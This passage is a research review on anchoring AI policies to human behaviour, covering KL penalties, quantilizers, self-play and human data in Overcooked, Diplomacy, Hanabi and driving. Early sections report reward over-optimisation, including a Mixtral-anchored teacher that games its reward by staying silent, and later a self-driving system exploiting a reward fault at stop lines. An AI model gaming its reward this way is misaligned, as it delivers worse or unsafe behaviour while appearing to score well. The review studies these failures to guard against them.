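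These reward models don't seem to have the worst kind of error, but Gao and colleagues found that similar models can still be over-optimised. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse. Limiting the score to a fixed range removes heavy tails, and pass-or-fail rewards do this automatically. In other cases a limit creates a new error. A program that trades shares, for example, would get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

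Heavy tails are a problem for quantilizers too. Picking at random from the top-scored fraction is the same as sampling from the human distribution until a score exceeds some threshold, a case Kwa and colleagues also analyse. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. Raising the threshold then eventually returns average quality to where it started, although the limit on harm still holds.

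### Anchoring to an imperfect copy

All these methods treat the human frequencies as known, but in practice the anchor is a network trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference can make a KL penalty ineffective. Imitation training keeps the divergence from people to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the final policy to the imitator small, but even together they don't limit the divergence from the final policy to people. Suppose people never take some harmful action, and the imitator and the final policy each give it a probability of one in a thousand. If the two policies are otherwise identical, the final policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite. A quantilizer has the same weakness, and with q = 0.01 it could take that action 10% of the time.

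A careful imitator has a reason to keep such possibilities open, because it can't be sure what people would do in a new kind of situation. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe its demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that fits the past data, another fits it equally well but switches to maximising the reward once some new event occurs.

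If the second program is only 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A system can then behave like the second program for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of at most 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). More human data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

This ideal imitator can't be computed, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real model. They trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation, using Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, as both the student and the anchor. The reward was a second program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They set a fixed limit on the total KL divergence over the conversation because they couldn't find a constant penalty that worked. A weak penalty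 had no effect once the system found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one prevented the system from learning.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, which scored a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used most of the allowance. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour, but the allowance was too small for it to get all the way there. GPT-3.5 judged pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version's 85% of the time.

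An allowance of 10 nats lets the trained policy always do something that the anchor would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the trained policy probably differed more from people than from Mixtral. The silences were no less frequent when conversations were made longer with the same allowance. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total divergence rather than the average per token, since a low average can hide one large divergence followed by thousands of small ones. The experiment used one reward and one model, and silence is a mild failure, but the result shows that an anchor can allow behaviour that people would hardly ever show.

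One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. In that case, a system that stays within a given divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the demonstrator.

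As the imitator learns, it needs help less often. But people must be available to answer its requests, as with DAgger, and it may prevent a system from finding good actions that no demonstrator would consider. Cohen and colleagues could not test such an imitator because they had no practical way to approximate one.

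## Tasks with human partners

In two-player competitive games such as chess, Go and backgammon, a program can become superhuman without any information about people. This is no longer true when a program has to work with people or compete against several of them at once.

### Why one opponent is a special case

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A pair of strategies x* and y* is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result. Because the players' interests are exactly opposed, a change that doesn't help the second player can't hurt the first:

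u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) for every strategy y

If the game is fair to both sides, the right-hand side is an even result. A player who uses x* therefore can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and an opponent's mistakes can only help. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that sound self-play methods approach such a strategy given enough computing power and memory.

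Programs may be far from an equilibrium, as the ring attack on KataGo showed. An equilibrium strategy also doesn't win as much as possible against weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, it picks each option a third of the time, so it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. A player who knew of that habit would play paper and win every round.

The guarantee disappears when the players share interests. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and both drivers score 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A program practises with copies of itself and starts out keeping right 51% of the time. Keeping right is then worth 0.51 and keeping left 0.49, so training makes keeping right more common, which raises its value further, until every copy keeps right. If the program had started at 49%, every copy would have ended up keeping left. Both versions get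 a perfect score in training, but the one that keeps right would score 0 every time with British drivers, who keep left.

The checker in this example makes no mistakes, since it scores every meeting correctly. But the value of an action depends on what the other driver does:

Q(a) = Σ h(b) · r(a,b)

Here h(b) is how often people in the other car choose action b, and r(a,b) is the score when the program chooses a and the other driver chooses b. Self-play replaces h with the program's own frequencies. To learn which side people use, the program needs evidence about people, such as records of their driving or a traffic law that states the convention. Language is a more extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

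A person's mistakes help a program that is competing with them but can hurt one that is cooperating with them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which a program expects perfect play from a person. In the competitive game, the program expects to score 3 but scores 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch where perfect play would earn both of them 8, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result available.

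The guarantee also fails with three or more players, even if their scores always add up to the same total. Suppose three players each name one of the others. If two players name each other, they share a prize of 3 and the third gets nothing. Otherwise each player gets 1. In one equilibrium, Ann and Bob name each other and Cath names Ann. But if Ann joins a group in which Bob and Cath always name each other, playing her part of that equilibrium earns her nothing. Self-play can still work well in practice with several players, as it has in six-player poker, a highly adversarial game.

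### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Both players receive the same reward for each soup. The researchers used five kitchen layouts, some so cramped that the cooks got in each other's way.

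Researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each layout, split the games into two sets, and trained an imitation network on each set. The first network was the practice partner for a program trained by reinforcement learning, and the second simulated a person in tests. Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person, often no better than a program that only imitated people. The program that had practised with the first network did better than both with the simulated person. Human choices were therefore more useful for predicting the partner than for choosing the program's own actions.

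The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of program. The program trained with the human model earned more than the self-play programs in three of the layouts and about as much as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapted. For example, some worked out which route a self-play program kept taking and stayed out of its way.

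The self-play programs behaved rigidly. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited for their human partner to empty it while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go in the same direction and kept bumping into people who didn't.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for these failures but thought it unlikely. An imitation network behaves more erratically than a self-play program, so practising with one might help only because it exposes the learner to more situations. In that case, any sufficiently varied partner would work just as well.

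Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found considerable support for this explanation. They trained 32 self-play programs that differed only in their random starting weights, and saved each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new program to work with all of them. These partners no longer learned, so the new program had to adapt to them.

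In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of programs. Teams that included the new program served significantly more soup than teams with any of the others, and people preferred it as a partner. When the researchers removed the less skilled partners from its training, the number of soups it served with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

One of the programs it beat had practised with an imitation network, as in the earlier study. But Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per layout and trained the network on half of that data, about a third as much human play as Carroll and colleagues had used. The result shows that many artificial partners can be better to practise with than one poor model of people, but not how they compare with a good model or with several models.

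Artificial variety works when there are few conventions to cover. If two cooks can pass each other on the left or the right, the chance that 32 independently trained programs all choose the same side is about one in two billion. A program that has practised with both kinds of partner can watch a new one and adjust. But if a task has 1,000 possible conventions, 32 programs can cover at most 3.2% of them. Two cooks also have time to watch each other, but two oncoming cars may not. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games might require an unrealistic number of partners.

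Partners trained only on the game's score also can't show what people want beyond that score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A program trained with Strouse and colleagues' method still added onions to the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports tests in which 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with programs trained to find different conventions. The people also followed several conventions, so a program that knew only the most common one would have failed with some of them. The best program narrowly outscored an expert human partner, but this result is uncertain because so few people took part.

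### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 to win, which is very hard without help. All players reveal their orders at the same moment. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the no-press version players can't talk, so they have to guess what others will do from previous moves and common habits. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3%.

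In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, starting from random networks. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction to reduce the effect of luck. This is as one would expect from the zero-sum argument.

The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another. Two of the opponents relied on human games. One, SearchBot, was an earlier program that searched with networks trained on human play. The other started from human-trained networks and improved through self-play, but still used the human-trained network to propose moves during training.

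| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play from human networks | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from human networks | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA used the same rules and the same method but different random numbers, and each did badly among copies of the other. They had apparently settled on different conventions, like the cars that learned to keep to different sides of the road. Human error can't explain the result, because neither run involved human play.

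Greater skill can partly make up for unfamiliar conventions. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*).

### Anchored search in Diplomacy and Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues took a search program for Diplomacy and added a penalty, again weighted by λ, for departing from human play. A network trained on human games served as the anchor, the model of human play used to calculate the penalty. They then ran games in which one copy of the search program played with six copies of the anchor.

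| λ | Average score among six imitators |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network did and played clearly better. With λ = 0.001, it scored about six points more than a search with no penalty, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors.

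The penalty can raise the score because this search also has to predict what the other six players will do, and it assumes that the same penalty applies to them. A smaller λ gives the program more freedom to find good moves but makes its predictions of the other players less humanlike. A moderate value probably does best because it balances these two effects. The opponents in this test were copies of the anchor, so the program had an unusually good model of them.

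The same researchers also tried anchored search in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they give a limited number of hints to help the team play cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores 0. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, a code that no person would immediately understand.

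Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation network on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from a website, in which people averaged 15.9 points. The table shows how often the search's choice matched the human move, and how well two copies of the search program scored when playing together. The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores go up to 25 rather than 1.

| λ | Human moves matched | Score of two copies |
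|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |

When the imitator sampled its moves, it scored far below the people it had learned from. Always taking the most likely move raised its score to 19.7. Removing rare mistakes helped a great deal, as in chess, and perhaps more here because three mistakes lose everything.

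Two copies of the program worked together better when they searched with a mild penalty than with none. Each copy's search predicted that its partner would play like the imitation network. Without a penalty neither copy played that way, so both predictions were wrong. When only one player searched and the other followed the imitation network, the mild penalty raised the score much less, from 20.6 to 21.2. In this test the penalty seems to have helped mainly by giving the two programs a shared convention. No people played with them, so the scores don't show how well the programs would cooperate with a person.

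### A tournament against people

In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy search, a single value of λ controlled both the program's own play and its predictions of how others would play. Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two in their 2022 program, Diplodocus. It modeled a population in which some players stay close to ordinary human play and others mostly pursue the best result. During a game, it drew the value of λ for its predictions at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001.

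Under the earlier formula, a one-percentage-point improvement in expected score raises an action's odds by only about 10% when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.0001, the program takes such an action almost every time. On the first turn, the researchers used larger values of λ throughout, including 0.01 for the program's own move, so that its openings would be varied and look more human.

Four programs played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The programs differed mainly in which players they had trained with.

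| Program | Other players during training | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies of itself, with no human data | 13% ± 3 |
| BRBot | Imitators of people | 23% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | Copies with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4 |

The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo rating among everyone who played at least five games. DORA came 32nd out of 43, although the same method had produced a superhuman player for the two-player game. The 14-point gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that Diplodocus-High is better. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is only 0.7 standard errors, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that the tournament shows which of these two is better, or that Diplodocus is better than the best people.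 Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Games among programs gave more precise results. In a mixed pool, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%. BRBot had learned the best response to an imitation network, which makes more serious blunders than people do, so it probably relied on blunders that better players don't make. A useful model of people has to include their ability to avoid bad moves as well as their habits.

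A program that started from networks trained on human data and then practised by ordinary self-play scored only 15% in the same pool, barely better than DORA's 13%, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In the Atari experiments, human examples could safely lose influence because the system could eventually learn everything it needed from the game's score. Self-play in Diplomacy provides no new information about people, so it cannot correct a program that drifts away from human conventions.

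### Driving

Driving combines both problems. Physics determines whether two cars collide, but safe driving also depends on what other drivers expect. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car has to follow people's rules about who goes first rather than rules it learned through self-play.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with a simple reward, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second segments. The reward penalised the car only for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. The objective added this reward to λ times the log-probability of the human driver's actions. Because the imitation term covers only situations in the recorded driving, the reward has more influence in situations that the drivers rarely met.

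On the most difficult segments, the combined method had 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone. It also had a reported 40% improvement over reinforcement learning alone, which swerved and accelerated abruptly. The reward didn't include comfort or normal driving style, so the system had to learn those from people.

The simulator replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements regardless of how the simulated car behaved. If the simulated car slowed down where the human driver hadn't, the car behind might drive into it. This favors systems that stay close to the recorded driver's behavior, and may explain some of the failures of reinforcement learning alone. The experiment shows that a reward can make an imitator safer, but it can't show how well either system coordinates with drivers who react.

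Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, took the opposite approach with Gigaflow, in which simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves on a very large scale. *SPACeR* (2025) cites this work as evidence that self-play can produce robust driving, but describes such systems' differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. Its method keeps self-play and adds a reward for driving the way a large model of human drivers predicts.

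Self-play may do better in driving than in Diplomacy because engineers can build many conventions, such as the direction of each lane, into the map and the reward. Conventions they leave out or reward badly remain a problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes cars trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. The cars nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding. But they ignored stop signs, exploited a fault in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. They also did worse than Gigaflow on two standard tests.

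Self-play can lead a car to rely too much on cooperation. Suppose two cars reach a junction, and each scores 1 if one goes and the other waits, 0 if both wait, and −10 if they crash. If the other car in self-play has learned always to give way, going scores 1 and waiting scores 0. But if people fail to give way 10% of the time, going scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, and waiting scores 0.1. Waiting is the better choice once people fail to give way more than one time in twelve. A more accurate score for crashes wouldn't help, because the score is already exact and the car instead needs to know how often people give way.

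*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests how much human data a driving system needs by comparing ordinary self-play with self-play anchored to short recordings of human driving. The table shows collision rates in simulated traffic that follows the intelligent driving model, a set of fixed rules.

| Maps used in self-play | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
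|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 22.4% | 25.5% |

Half an hour of human driving helped considerably, and three hours helped less. More varied practice helped even more, lowering the collision rate of self-play without human data from 10.1% with 1,000 maps to 7.6% with 50,000. In the smaller experiments, human data may therefore have helped partly by making up for too little practice, as Strouse and colleagues' results suggest for Overcooked. Traffic that follows fixed rules also can't test whether a car understands human conventions.

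In chess, a program with a perfect checker could win without any record of human moves. A driving program at a junction also needs information about how people behave, even if its checker is perfect, and records of how often people make each choice provide it. The program can use these records without imitating the people in them. If people often fail to give way, it should allow for this and wait.

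People can also change their behavior in response to the program. In Carroll and colleagues' study, people learned to work around their artificial partners, but the imitation network was trained on games between people, so its data had no examples of this. Drivers might similarly learn that self-driving cars always stop for them, and begin to pull out in front of those cars more often. Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new records of people playing with the current program and retraining the human model on them, much as DAgger collects new labels for the situations its learner reaches.
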